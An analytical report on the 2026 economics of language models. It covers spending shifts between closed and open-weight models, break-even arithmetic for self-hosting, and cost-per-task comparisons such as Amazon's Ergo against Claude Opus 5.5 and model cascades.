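In July, GPT-5-Nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, accounted for 85% of the tokens that OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. From 4 to 16 September, customers sent more than twice as many tokens to Luna and Nano as to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but spent one-ninth as much on them. The average token on the two premium models therefore cost at least 18 times as much.

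In August, after Opus 5 came out at half the price of Fable 5, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them switched to Opus 5 than to any other model. Fable 5's share of gateway spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%, while Anthropic's total share barely moved, from 65% to 64%. Opus 5 was the newer model, so these teams may have given up little or no quality. A month earlier, Vercel had written that customers who wanted to cut costs on Anthropic's models would have to leave Anthropic. That was reasonable when Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, cost about two thirds of the gateway's average price, but Opus 5 and then Haiku 5.5 let customers cut costs without leaving.

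Some buyers switched to a more expensive model. Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days of being added to the gateway it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Other buyers stayed with the cheaper model they already used. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at a higher price than version 3.0, and by the end of the month version 3.5 had only 7% of the family's tokens, while version 3.0 still had 90%.

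### Hosted open-weight models

Gateway records leave little doubt that software teams moved a large volume of work to hosted open-weight models. Much of that work seems to have come from models that were already cheap. Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway, which came largely from its cheap Flash models, fell from 38% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose to a quarter. In July, DeepSeek's share of the tokens used by personal assistants more than tripled and Google's fell by more than half. Vercel concludes that most of the token share Google lost went to DeepSeek.

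Moves of this kind save a smaller share of the bill than the share of tokens they shift. If an application sent 40% of its tokens to a cheap model that accounted for 10% of its bill, replacing that model would save at most 10% of the bill, even if the new model were free.

Open-weight models began to take a noticeable share of spending in July, when Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 accounted for more than 90% of the growth in that share. Vercel calls the demand for Kimi K3 "new rather than diverted", but its only evidence is that use of older Kimi models hardly fell, so Kimi K3 may still have taken usage from Claude or GPT. In August the open-weight share of spending rose by another 5.4 percentage points. Anthropic lost about one of those points, and OpenAI, Google and the other closed developers lost the rest.

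Coding is the work most buyers have in mind when they compare these models with Claude, and little of the spending on it has shifted to them. In May, DeepSeek handled 49% of coding agents' tokens on Vercel's gateway but received 4% of the spending, while Anthropic handled 28% of the tokens and received 70% of the spending. By July, DeepSeek's share of coding tokens had fallen to nearly a third, and Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Vercel says customers pay for better models where mistakes are expensive, though habit could also explain its data.

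### Models on the buyer's own machines

Gateway figures show almost nothing about self-hosting, and Ramp's records show little more. If a firm rents its server, Ramp would probably record a payment to a cloud company, which looks the same whether the server runs a language model or a website. A firm that moved all its work from Claude to its own copy of Qwen would disappear from Vercel's index and would appear in Ramp's adoption figures to have stopped using AI.

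Downloads and surveys are poor substitutes for usage records of self-hosted models, so self-hosting could be growing quickly or hardly at all. Constellation Research lists downloads and local experiments as evidence that developers are interested, but considers it harder to tell whether they lead to production use. One copy of a model can serve a million requests a day or sit unused on a laptop, and an automated system may download the same files many times. Tunguz's 70% covers use "in some capacity", so a team that calls DeepSeek's API for one minor feature could count the same as a team that runs its own servers. Surveys also depend on respondents knowing what they use, and more than a quarter of VentureBeat's respondents were unsure.

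### Total spending as prices fell

| Record | Period (2026) | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | May | +20% | +43% | almost +20% |
| Vercel | June | +29% | +27% | about flat |
| Vercel | July | +59% | +37% | –13.6% |
| Kharazian (Ramp) | October | about +29% (calculated) | +1.65% | –21% |
| OpenRouter | Early January to late November | 52 times | 8.4 times | –84% |

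Spending on Vercel's gateway rose about 2.5-fold between April and July, almost exactly as fast as token volume, so the average token cost about the same in both months. The share of cheaper open-weight models tripled over the same period, but the average closed-model token became about 30% more expensive.

The July fall in the average price came entirely from changes in which models customers used. Vercel calculates that the price would have stayed essentially flat with June's mix of models. Cuts to published prices had more effect from August, after OpenAI cut the price of Luna.

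Growth in spending then slowed sharply, at least among Ramp's customers. The heaviest spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, to about $7,200 a month. By October Ramp put the figure at $10,200, so either those firms had raised their spending again or Ramp had changed its calculation. Total AI spending rose only 1.65% in October, with OpenAI up 2.1% and Anthropic up 0.5%. If the price and spending figures cover the same month, token use grew by about 29%, just enough to offset the lower price. On OpenRouter, too, weekly spending has grown more slowly than token use since early October.

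Engineering teams still account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, though their spending has fallen from its summer high. Customer support has grown fastest, from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects support teams to rely on cheaper and faster models, so their growth may increase token use much more than spending.

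## Break-even calculations for running a model on one's own hardware

Usage records reveal almost nothing about self-hosting, so most of the evidence on whether it saves money comes from break-even calculations. A firm that buys a machine breaks even when its monthly savings have covered the purchase:

break-even time in months = hardware cost ÷ (monthly API bill avoided − monthly cost of power, space and staff)

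Suppose a $60,000 server replaces a $4,000 monthly bill and costs $1,000 a month to run. It breaks even after 20 months. If it costs $4,000 a month to run, it never breaks even. A firm that rents a machine has no purchase to recover, so it saves money in any month when the avoided bill exceeds the cost of rent and staff.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to nine open-weight models and compared them with closed models at 2025 prices. The table shows four of the nine.

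| Model | Hardware | Tokens a month | Months to break even against Claude Opus 4 | Months to break even against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 16 Nvidia A100s, $240,000 | 507 million | 8.7 | 69.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2 A100s, $30,000 | 139 million | 3.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 A100, $15,000 | 120 million | 2.3 | 17.8 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1 RTX 5090 graphics card, $2,000 | 127 million | 0.3 | 2.3 |

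These results favour self-hosting in two ways. Pan and colleagues list staff, cooling and networking among the costs, but their formula includes only chips and electricity. They also assume the firm uses every token the machine can produce in working hours. They recommend small models such as EXAONE to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and quote payback times of 0.3 to 3 months. At 10 million tokens a month, the EXAONE machine would take 29 months to pay for itself against GPT-5, not 2.3. They call a company large if it uses more than 50 million tokens a month, but at 50 million the machine for Kimi K2 would take about 59 years to pay for itself.

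The published figures also contain an error. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same listed prices, but Kimi K2 breaks even after 69.3 months against one and 63.1 months against the other.

### Kimi K2 at 2026 prices

Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and takes up about 1,000 gigabytes in 8-bit format, so it needs 16 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Together the chips produce 800 tokens a second. At that speed, 506.9 million tokens take 176 hours, or 22 eight-hour days, though Pan and colleagues say they assumed 160 hours. Each chip draws 400 watts, so at their price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $169 a month.

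If all the replaced tokens would have cost $10 per million, the output price of GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, the firm saves $5,069 a month in token charges, or $4,900 after electricity, and the machine pays for itself in just over four years. If they would have cost $0.28 per million, the output price of DeepSeek V4 Flash at its April launch, the firm saves $142 a month in token charges. That is less than the cost of electricity, so the firm would lose money every month even if the chips were free.

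Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the $10 case.

| Assumption | Time to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 per million, 176 hours a month, electricity only | 4.1 years |
| The machine is busy day and night | 1 year |
| The firm uses a tenth of the tokens | 41 years |
| The hardware costs half as much | 2 years |
| A third of the tokens are input, at $2 per million | 5.6 years |
| The firm borrows the $240,000 at 10% interest | 5.3 years |
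| Someone spends 20 hours a month on the machine, at $78 an hour | 6 years |
| API prices fall by 17% a year | 8.1 years |
| API prices fall by 30% a year | Never |

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the full cost of a mid-level security analyst in the United States as $78 an hour. At that rate, 63 hours of work a month, or about 14 a week, would use up the saving.

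Falling prices hurt the investment most because the firm pays for the hardware at the start and saves money later, when the tokens it avoids buying would have cost less. If prices fall by 30% a year, the bills the firm avoids will never total more than about $173,000, which is less than the chips cost. The 17% in the table is the yearly fall in OpenRouter's average list prices. The price of a given level of capability falls by 71% a year, and at that rate the avoided bills total only $52,000. The 71% rate is the better guide for a firm that would keep running Kimi K2, because each year it could buy equally good answers elsewhere for less.

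A firm can avoid some of this by loading a better open-weight model onto the same machine, if the model fits in memory. Kimi K3 would not fit, because it needs about 1,490 gigabytes even in a 4-bit format and the 16 chips hold 1,280.

### Busy machines and idle ones

The second and third rows of the table differ by a factor of about 40 solely because the machine gets different amounts of work. Differences in workload explain much of the disagreement between published estimates. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) measured open-weight models on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and found that they cost 2 to 26 times less there than through a cloud API. One benchmark run on Qwen3-235B cost $92.07 through the API and $6.85 on the server.

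Those figures come from the server's measured speed and assume it is always busy, but the owner also pays for idle hours. A 26-fold advantage disappears if the server is busy less than 4% of the time, and a twofold advantage disappears below 50%. Many firms can easily exceed 4%, but 50% is hard to reach because a server used only in office hours is busy at most about a quarter of the time.

Patil, who found that the cost of running models on rented H100s rises sharply at low traffic, also looked for the traffic at which self-hosting becomes cheaper than an API. Running Mixtral 8x7B on two H100s became cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro's output price of $12 per million tokens at between one and two requests a second. The comparison understates the API's cost by leaving out input charges, and overstates it by leaving out caching, batch discounts and negotiated prices.

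The same test gives a very different result against GPT-6 Luna, a far newer model than Mixtral. Patil's requests had two input tokens for every output token, so at Luna's prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, they cost $0.70 per million output tokens. Mixtral in 16-bit format costs $0.87 even with the machines full, so it is always more expensive than Luna. In 8-bit format its cost can fall to $0.52, but it is cheaper than Luna only above 25 requests a second, or over two million a day.

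Firms whose customers are waiting for responses can't always run their machines at full capacity either. Patil required that 99% of requests get their first token within 0.3 seconds and later tokens at least every 0.05 seconds. Meeting this requirement raised the cost per token by 13% to 91%, depending on the model. For Mixtral, it meant limiting traffic to 10 requests a second, and at that rate a million output tokens cost $1.67.

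The number of simultaneous users has a similar effect on small hardware. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested graphics cards that a small business could buy. With prompts of about 2,000 tokens, an RTX 5090 running the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B produced 889 tokens a second for 16 simultaneous requests and 1,683 for 64. The cost per token therefore nearly halved, but each user's reply came at about half the speed. A $500 RTX 5060 Ti levelled off at about 410 tokens a second, and with 64 requests the typical wait for the first token was 37 seconds.

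Longer inputs also raise the cost per output token. At 25 requests a second, Patil found that requests with 4,096 input and 1,024 output tokens cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much per output token as short chats. Pan and colleagues assume two output tokens for every input token, but in the example agent session from the price lists, the model reads more than 100 tokens for each one it writes, so their speeds are a poor guide to agent workloads. A firm planning to run agents needs to measure its own machine on its own mix of tokens.

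Running one copy of a model on more chips can raise the cost of each token. When Patil moved Mixtral from two A100s to four, output rose by only a third, so each token cost 50% more. Running a second copy makes sense once the first is full, but until then the extra chips raise costs with no additional customers to serve.

### The volume at which a rented server wins

For a rented machine, the break-even volume is the monthly rent divided by the API price per token. A firm saves money only if the machine can produce more tokens than that in a month, and the table compares the two volumes. The rents assume a month of about 730 hours, and none of the figures include staff costs.

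| Rented machine | Monthly rent | API price per million tokens | Volume needed | What the machine can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data-centre GPU | about $2,230 | $0.60 | 3.7 billion | 0.29 billion, at 70% utilisation |
| The same GPU | about $2,230 | $0.15 | 14.9 billion | 0.29 billion, at 70% utilisation |
| One RTX 5090 | $270 | $0.065 | 4.2 billion | 47 billion |
| Eight B300s | $24,800 | about $0.31 | 79 billion | about 128 billion |

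The first two rows come from *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026), which concludes that one GPU can't break even on token prices alone. At the speed it measured, the API would have to charge about $7.75 per million tokens for renting to pay off.

The third row uses the processing speed and rental price from *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026). A card rented for $0.37 an hour processed 17,700 tokens a second with a small model, so a million tokens cost $0.0058. The host Groq charged $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens for the somewhat stronger Llama 3.1 8B, and the table uses the average of the two prices. Renting the card is cheaper if it is busy more than about 9% of the time.

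One machine is more than 100 times as fast as the other, which matters far more than the difference in rent. Self-hosting is most favourable for small models that run on cheap cards and process many short requests at once.

The last row covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, a current large model. It assumes a retail rent of $4.25 per chip-hour and the speed SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3 in August. To match Moonshot's own API price, a server would have to complete about 15,000 of the example agent sessions a month, or 500 a day, which is 62% of its capacity running day and night. A firm whose programmers work 176 hours a month can't break even unless it also runs jobs at night or rents the server only for the hours it needs.

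### The right price to compare with

Comparisons with a frontier model's price make self-hosting look much better than it is. Knoop and Holtmann calculate how long a $2,000 RTX 5090 takes to pay for itself, assuming 30 million tokens a day, half input and half output. The last row below applies their method to Groq's price for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Alternative | Price per million tokens | Days to break even |
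|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $15 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | $1.13 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.23 | 292 |
| A similar open-weight model at a third-party host | $0.065 | about 1,060 |

The four-day break-even is correct for a firm that moves from Opus 4.5 to Qwen3-8B on its own card, but it combines the savings from changing the model and changing the host. At 30 million tokens a day, Opus would cost $450, Qwen3-8B from a hosting service would cost $1.95, and electricity to run it on the card would cost about 6 cents. More than 99% of the saving comes from switching to the smaller model, which the firm could do without buying hardware. Owning the card saves only the remaining $1.89 a day.

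The fair comparison for self-hosting is with the same open-weight model at a third-party host. Hosts are hard to beat on price because they batch requests from many customers. Comparing self-hosting with a closed model is fair only if the firm has a reason not to use any host, such as a legal bar on sending data outside. If the smaller model can't do the job, neither way of running it saves money.

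Payback time also depends on volume. At one million tokens a day, the card would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself against GPT-5 nano. Long documents slow payback because each output token takes more electricity. By Knoop and Holtmann's formula, payback against GPT-5 nano takes about 14% longer with 8,000-token documents and two and a half times as long with 32,000-token ones, much less than the 5- to 30-fold increase they report.

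Ignoring the cache discount can reverse the result of a break-even calculation. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared one developer's monthly Claude bill of $8,785 with the cost of four B200 chips. Without caching, the same Claude tokens would have cost $77,059, and a firm using that figure would expect to save 86% by switching to the chips. But a dedicated set of chips cost $10,752, or 22% more than the actual Claude bill. Only a share of the machine, at $2,560, was cheaper.

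In that comparison, Claude also processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as the self-hosted model, at $0.57 per million against $11.87 on the dedicated chips and $2.83 on the shared ones. The total bill is the right comparison if the developer got as much done either way, but otherwise the self-hosted option bought less work. The study extrapolates to 100 developers, for a monthly cost of $879,000 with Claude and $256,000 on shared machines. Ramp's records suggest that few firms spend that much per person.

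### Staff and small workloads

Staff costs hardly matter when volume is large enough. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that one conversational assistant would cost about $6 million a year through a closed model's API and $200,000 on the operator's own hardware. The API figure uses list prices, and the hardware figure leaves out engineers, on-call staff and model development. But the $5.8 million difference would pay for 29 engineers at $200,000 each, so the study is probably right that labour would not close the gap.

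A service with a hundredth of the traffic would have an API bill of $60,000, less than the cost of one engineer working on it for four months of the year. The amount of hardware would not fall in proportion to traffic either, because the firm needs enough chips to hold the model however few people use it.

Casoria and colleagues modelled work of this smaller size for a security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. In their base case, 1,000 alerts arrive each day and about 208 need an analyst. They simulated 10,000 possible outcomes for each set-up, varying the model's accuracy, the time it saves and the number of alerts.

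The study's most accurate self-hosted model has 180 billion parameters and needs five rented H100s. The study uses a rent of $8 an hour for each, roughly the average list price at Amazon, Microsoft and Google in September 2026, for a total of $960 a day. At the study's average values, analysts cost about $4,800 a day and the model saves 13% of their time, worth around $630, so the centre loses money by adopting it. The same work takes about 21 million tokens a day, which would cost $111 at the rates the study uses for its best closed model, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

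The study leaves out batching and caching, so it assumes a slower model and, by its own account, overstates the number of chips needed. Better software would not lower this centre's costs, though, because the centre would still need five H100s to hold the model, at $960 a day. It would have to process about 8,600 alerts a day before the API cost as much. Casoria and colleagues cite a median of roughly 100 alerts a day for real organisations, with the largest approaching 1,000, though some other reports give figures above 10,000.

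Newer hardware would narrow the gap. Two B300s, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the same model and cost $204 a day at $4.25 an hour each. The centre would then save more on analysts than it spent on chips, not counting set-up costs. It would still pay nearly twice as much as with the API, and it would have to run the servers itself.

### Hardware the user already owns

A person who already has a suitable computer has no hardware cost to recover, so only electricity and time count. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, an RTX 5090 answering questions about 8,000-token documents used about 3 cents of electricity per million output tokens, enough for nearly 2,000 answers, at the US price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. The same answers would cost about $0.88 at Groq's prices for Llama 3.1 8B and $2.10 on GPT-6 Luna.

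The measurement covers only the graphics card. Knoop and Holtmann estimate that the rest of the computer and its cooling add another 20 to 40%, and they suggest multiplying the result by two or slightly more for western European electricity prices. After these corrections, running the model locally still saves money, but the saving is a dollar or two for 2,000 answers. One hour of a $78-an-hour employee's time, spent installing software or fixing a fault, costs as much as about 170,000 answers from the host.

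Time spent waiting for responses can cost even more. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ran very large open-weight models on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which handles one request at a time. Queries took 150 to 260 seconds on average, against 17 to 51 seconds for closed models in the cloud. The local queries also used an estimated 3.7 to 6.4 times as much energy, although the cloud figure comes from published estimates rather than measurement.

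The extra energy hardly matters to the owner, since even the most demanding model used about 10 watt-hours per query, which costs 0.15 cents at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The delay matters more, because an extra 100 seconds costs a dollar for someone who is paid $36 an hour and has nothing else to do while they wait.

Running a model on one's own hardware makes most sense for work that doesn't need immediate results. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) tested a small model, phi4-mini, on classifying sensor readings with an older laptop graphics card. Electricity for 100,000 readings a day cost $0.064, compared with $32.10 for GPT-5.4 mini at its June price. The power use implies about six hours of computing a day, so the laptop could do the work overnight.

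At Luna's current price, the same readings would cost around $4.30 a day. The owner would still save about $1,500 a year, but in June the apparent annual saving was nearly $12,000. Anyone could have saved most of that difference by switching to a cheaper hosted model.

### Governments

Some governments consider training their own model as well as hosting one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the development of Singapore's SEA-LION models and Switzerland's Apertus. It describes the costs of buying and building and reports how much computing several projects used, but it gives no break-even figure.

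Buying tokens is the cheapest way for a government to start. It can also pay a vendor for a private copy of a model, which Lu and colleagues think can cost less than tokens for steady, heavy use and more for light use. Two other options are to adapt an open-weight model to local languages and laws or to train a model from scratch. Both add development costs to the hardware cost in the break-even formula.

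Adapting a model can be cheap. A 9-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION took 1,350 H100-hours of computing, which would cost $2,700 at $2 an hour. A 70-billion-parameter version took about 76,000 chip-hours, or $152,000 at the same rate. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours, or $12 million. These figures leave out staff and data, and may leave out experiments. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final training run, which would put the computing cost of Apertus at $14 million to $48 million.

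At $10 per million tokens, a government would have to replace 1.2 trillion tokens to recover $12 million, not counting the cost of machines to run the model. At $0.28, it would have to replace 43 trillion. It could also download another developer's weights for free, so token prices alone can hardly justify training from scratch. The stronger reasons are control and support for languages that commercial developers neglect, and both projects began for such reasons.

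Volume is uncertain too, because citizens and officials can keep using commercial chatbots. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. Lu and colleagues also note that the main commercial developers replace or retire their models within months to about a year, and a government that builds its own has to keep paying for new versions to stay close to theirs.

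Buying also carries long-term risks, because a vendor can end an introductory price once a department depends on its service, and moving to another vendor costs money. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that some governments buy now and build later, while paying for small pilots and test sets that keep that option open. Training and hardware are getting cheaper, which is a reason to wait, but staff who have never trained a model will find it harder to start.

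The SEA-LION team reduced its model from up to 70 billion parameters in the third version to 27 billion in the fourth, partly because of running costs. Users in Southeast Asia had told the team that they preferred smaller models because they were cheaper to deploy.

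## Controlled tests of whether a cheaper model can do the work

Break-even calculations assume that the cheaper model can do the job, and usage records show which models buyers chose but not how well those models performed. Controlled tests measure performance by giving the models the same tasks and grading the results.

Comparing token prices is a poor substitute for a controlled test, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same task and succeed at different rates. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that costs a quarter as much as Claude Opus 5.5 for input and 15% as much for output. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Bien ran each model once on an agent that turns a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Opus cost $1.04 and Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35. Ergo's exact cost is uncertain because its service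 didn't report cache writes. Ergo used 23% more output tokens, mostly for reasoning, and found 20 verified links, while Opus found 32. Bien decided that Opus was worth paying three to five times as much for on this job.

### The expected cost of a task

Leaving waiting aside, Zellinger and Thomson's formula for the average cost of a task, which also sets the premium that a closed seller can charge, is:

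expected cost of a task = cost of the attempt + chance of failure × loss from a failure

Two models cost the same overall when the loss from a failure equals the difference in their cost per attempt divided by the difference in their success rates. If a failure costs more than that, the more expensive, more reliable model is cheaper overall.

Zellinger and Thomson gave six models 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a public set of mathematics problems. Three of the models (o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) reason at length before answering, and the other three (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B) do not. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

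In the paper's main analysis, the reasoning models were the better value once a mistake cost more than 20 cents, though the abstract gives the threshold as one cent. The discrepancy hardly matters for office work, because if a mistake means spending five minutes redoing the task, it costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Delay matters more, since when each minute of waiting costs $5, the reasoning models are the better value only if a mistake costs more than $10.

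The questions come from the benchmark's training set, so the models may have seen some of them, or similar ones. The threshold also rises with the cost per task, and each question cost only cents to answer, while an agent's task can cost dollars.

### Amazon's coding test

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design, that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of them on the first attempt, and Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo's average task cost $1.41 and took 14.3 minutes. Amazon's cloud division says Ergo cost about a tenth as much as Opus and was 3.5 times as fast, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), which would mean the average Opus task cost about $14.10 and took about 50 minutes.

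| Loss from a failed task | Ergo alone | Opus 5.5 alone | Ergo first, then Opus for the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.87 | $15.57 | $7.76 |
| $64 | $23.55 | $23.51 | $15.70 |
| $200 | $70.61 | $43.50 | $35.69 |

Opus is the cheaper of the two when a failure costs more than about $64, or 49 minutes of work at $78 an hour. A programmer can easily take longer than that to find and fix a failed change to a large program, but probably not to fix a failed throwaway script.

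The threshold is much lower for a smaller job. The example session from the price lists costs $3.00 on Opus 5.5 and $0.50 on Ergo at Amazon's list prices, if both use the same number of tokens. With Amazon's success rates, Opus is cheaper overall once a failure costs more than about $12.60, which is less than the cost of ten minutes of the same person's time.

Waiting time has the opposite effect. If an employee paid $36 an hour sat idle for the extra 36 minutes that Opus took, the delay would cost about $21 per task and raise the threshold from $64 to about $172. Most programmers do something else while an agent works, so $64 is usually the closer estimate.

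The last column of the table describes a firm that tries Ergo on every task and gives Opus only the ones Ergo fails. The column assumes that a free check catches every failure and that Opus costs no more than usual on those tasks. The firm pays $6.29 per task in tokens, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything, and should complete at least as many tasks as Opus alone. If checking weren't free, the firm would still spend less than with Opus alone as long as checking cost less than $7.81 per task.

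A simpler measure divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate, which gives $2.16 per completed task for Ergo and $16.53 for Opus. Zellinger and Thomson consider this kind of measure flawed because it assumes a model will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. A model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

The tenfold gap in cost is also larger than prices alone can explain. No standard rate for Opus 5.5 is more than about 6.7 times Ergo's, so at list prices Opus must have used at least 50% more tokens on Amazon's tasks. In Bien's run, however, Ergo used more output tokens. A buyer can't assume that the ratio from either test will hold for other work.

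### How the choice of test changes the answer

Amazon published results for 12 tests, five of which measure the share of tasks passed on the first attempt. Amazon gave costs only for AI SWE, the coding test above, so the last column below assumes that the two models' costs differ by as much on the other tests.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Opus is cheaper if a failure costs more than |
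|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | 65.4% | 58.6% | 85.3% | $64 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5% | 13.1% | 60.1% | $32 |
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2% | 77.9% | 71.3% | Never |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2% | 63.3% | 65.2% | $67 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public) | 21.3% | 35.7% | 61.2% | $32 |

DeepSWE, on which Ergo looks both better and cheaper than Opus, doesn't separate strong models well. GPT-5.5, a generation older, came within about two points of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but trailed it by 30 points on AI SWE. GDPval-AA, a public test of professional work, separates them even less. All 13 models in Amazon's table scored between 78.7 and 90.8 on it, including one that passed only 4% of the AI SWE tasks.

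The sponsor's interest shows most clearly in the comparison with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's own tests but lost on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that its own tasks are more objective because no model can have trained on them. That is a fair point, but Amazon also chose the tasks, and they may favor a model it built. The tasks are private, so buyers outside Amazon can't check.

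The result against Opus is more trustworthy, because Amazon had no reason to publish a 20-point deficit unless it was real. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, a senior vice-president at Amazon's cloud division, said in the launch speech that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest closed models, "but it's close". "Close" overstates Ergo's performance on the long tasks, where Opus succeeded three times as often.

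The price tracker *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers on 3 December, and several of them, including the cheapest, served a compressed version of the model with 4-bit weights. The tracker records no accuracy scores, so a buyer can't tell whether these versions are as accurate as the one Amazon tested. One host also accepted only 262,000 tokens of context, a quarter of the model's usual limit. Earlier measurements found large differences in accuracy between hosts of the same Llama model, so a published score is best treated as applying only to the developer's own set-up.

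### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

On each of the 12 tests in Amazon's table, the best open-weight model beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were among the strongest closed models on sale before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On ten of the 12, the best open-weight model lost to Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. By early December, open-weight models were therefore roughly ten weeks to six months behind closed ones, at least on the kinds of work in the table.

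An open-weight model that lags the frontier by a few months can still succeed on far fewer tasks. On Ultra Long Horizon, Opus 4.8 passed 5.7% of tasks, Ergo 20.5%, Opus 5.5 60.1% and Fable 5.2 72.6%. Closed models improved so quickly on long tasks that an open-weight model far better than anything available in the spring still couldn't do most of what the frontier models could.

Outside rankings show a larger gap than Amazon's public scores do. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that the Agent Arena Index ranked Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall in early December, behind about 28 closed models or versions. ByteFuture's *Model Benchmarks* reproduces a chart by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, in which open-weight models sit hundreds of Elo points below the closed ones. Elo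 is a rating system from chess in which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. The post is undated but treats Fable 5 as current, so the chart probably predates both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo.

### Sending only the hard requests to a large model

In routing, software sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. A cascade is a form of routing that starts every request with the small model. In *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, Chen, Chen and Yen (2026) built a cascade with two checks. First, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the model knows the answer. If the model answers, the software then checks how much probability it gave to its choice. A low score on either check sends the question to the next larger model.

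The tests of the cascade mainly used MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and then GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o, the closed model in the fifth row, dates from 2024.

| Cascade | Test | Accuracy | Largest model alone | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, then 70B | MMLU | 83.2% | 83.6% | 36% of computing |
| Llama 3B, then 8B, then 70B | MMLU | 81.5% | 83.6% | 44% of computing |
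| Qwen3 8B, then 32B | MMLU | 80.0% | 79.5% | 33% of computing |
| Qwen3 4B, then 32B | MMLU | 75.0% | 79.5% | 53% of computing |
| Llama 70B, then GPT-4o | MMLU | 86.9% | 86.4% | 60% of GPT-4o's tokens |
| Llama 8B, then 70B | GPQA | 51.8% | 52.2% | 4% of computing |

The first row is the most encouraging, since the loss of accuracy was well within chance and the running time fell by a third. The Qwen3 4B cascade saved more computing but offered a worse trade-off. If a question costs a tenth of a cent on the 32B model, the cascade saves about half of that but gets 4.5 more questions wrong in every hundred, so it loses money overall if a wrong answer costs more than about 1.2 cents.

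The 60% in the GPT-4o row appears to leave out the cost of running the 70B model on every question. If the 70B model costs a tenth as much per question as GPT-4o, the saving is 50%.

The reported 4% saving on GPQA is probably not real. The classifier let the small model try only 21 of the 448 questions, and the 4% matches a count that includes the small model's work on those 21 alone. But the classifier reads the small model's activity three quarters of the way through its layers, so the small model had to do most of its work on the other 427 questions too. Counting that work would add roughly 8% of the large model's computing, for a net loss of about 4%. A cascade saves computing only when the small model can handle a good share of the requests.

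The cascade also has to pass up the requests that the small model is likely to get wrong. Suppose a small model gets 30% of requests wrong, a large one gets 10% wrong, and the cascade passes 40% of requests to the large model. If it chose them at random, the overall error rate would be 22%. If the passed requests include 25 of the small model's 30 errors per hundred requests, and the large model gets a fifth of all the passed requests wrong because they are harder, the rate falls to 13%.

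This is why Llama 3.1 405B, which judges its own answers well, was the best first model in Zellinger and Thomson's cascades, although it did worse than Llama 3.3 70B on the hard maths questions. The cascade that started with it beat the large model alone even when a mistake cost up to $10,000. With waiting priced at 50 cents a minute, the other cascades generally lost to the large model once a mistake cost more than $10. The 405B model also graded all the models' answers, which Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge may have slightly inflated its results, and each cascade was tested on only 250 questions.

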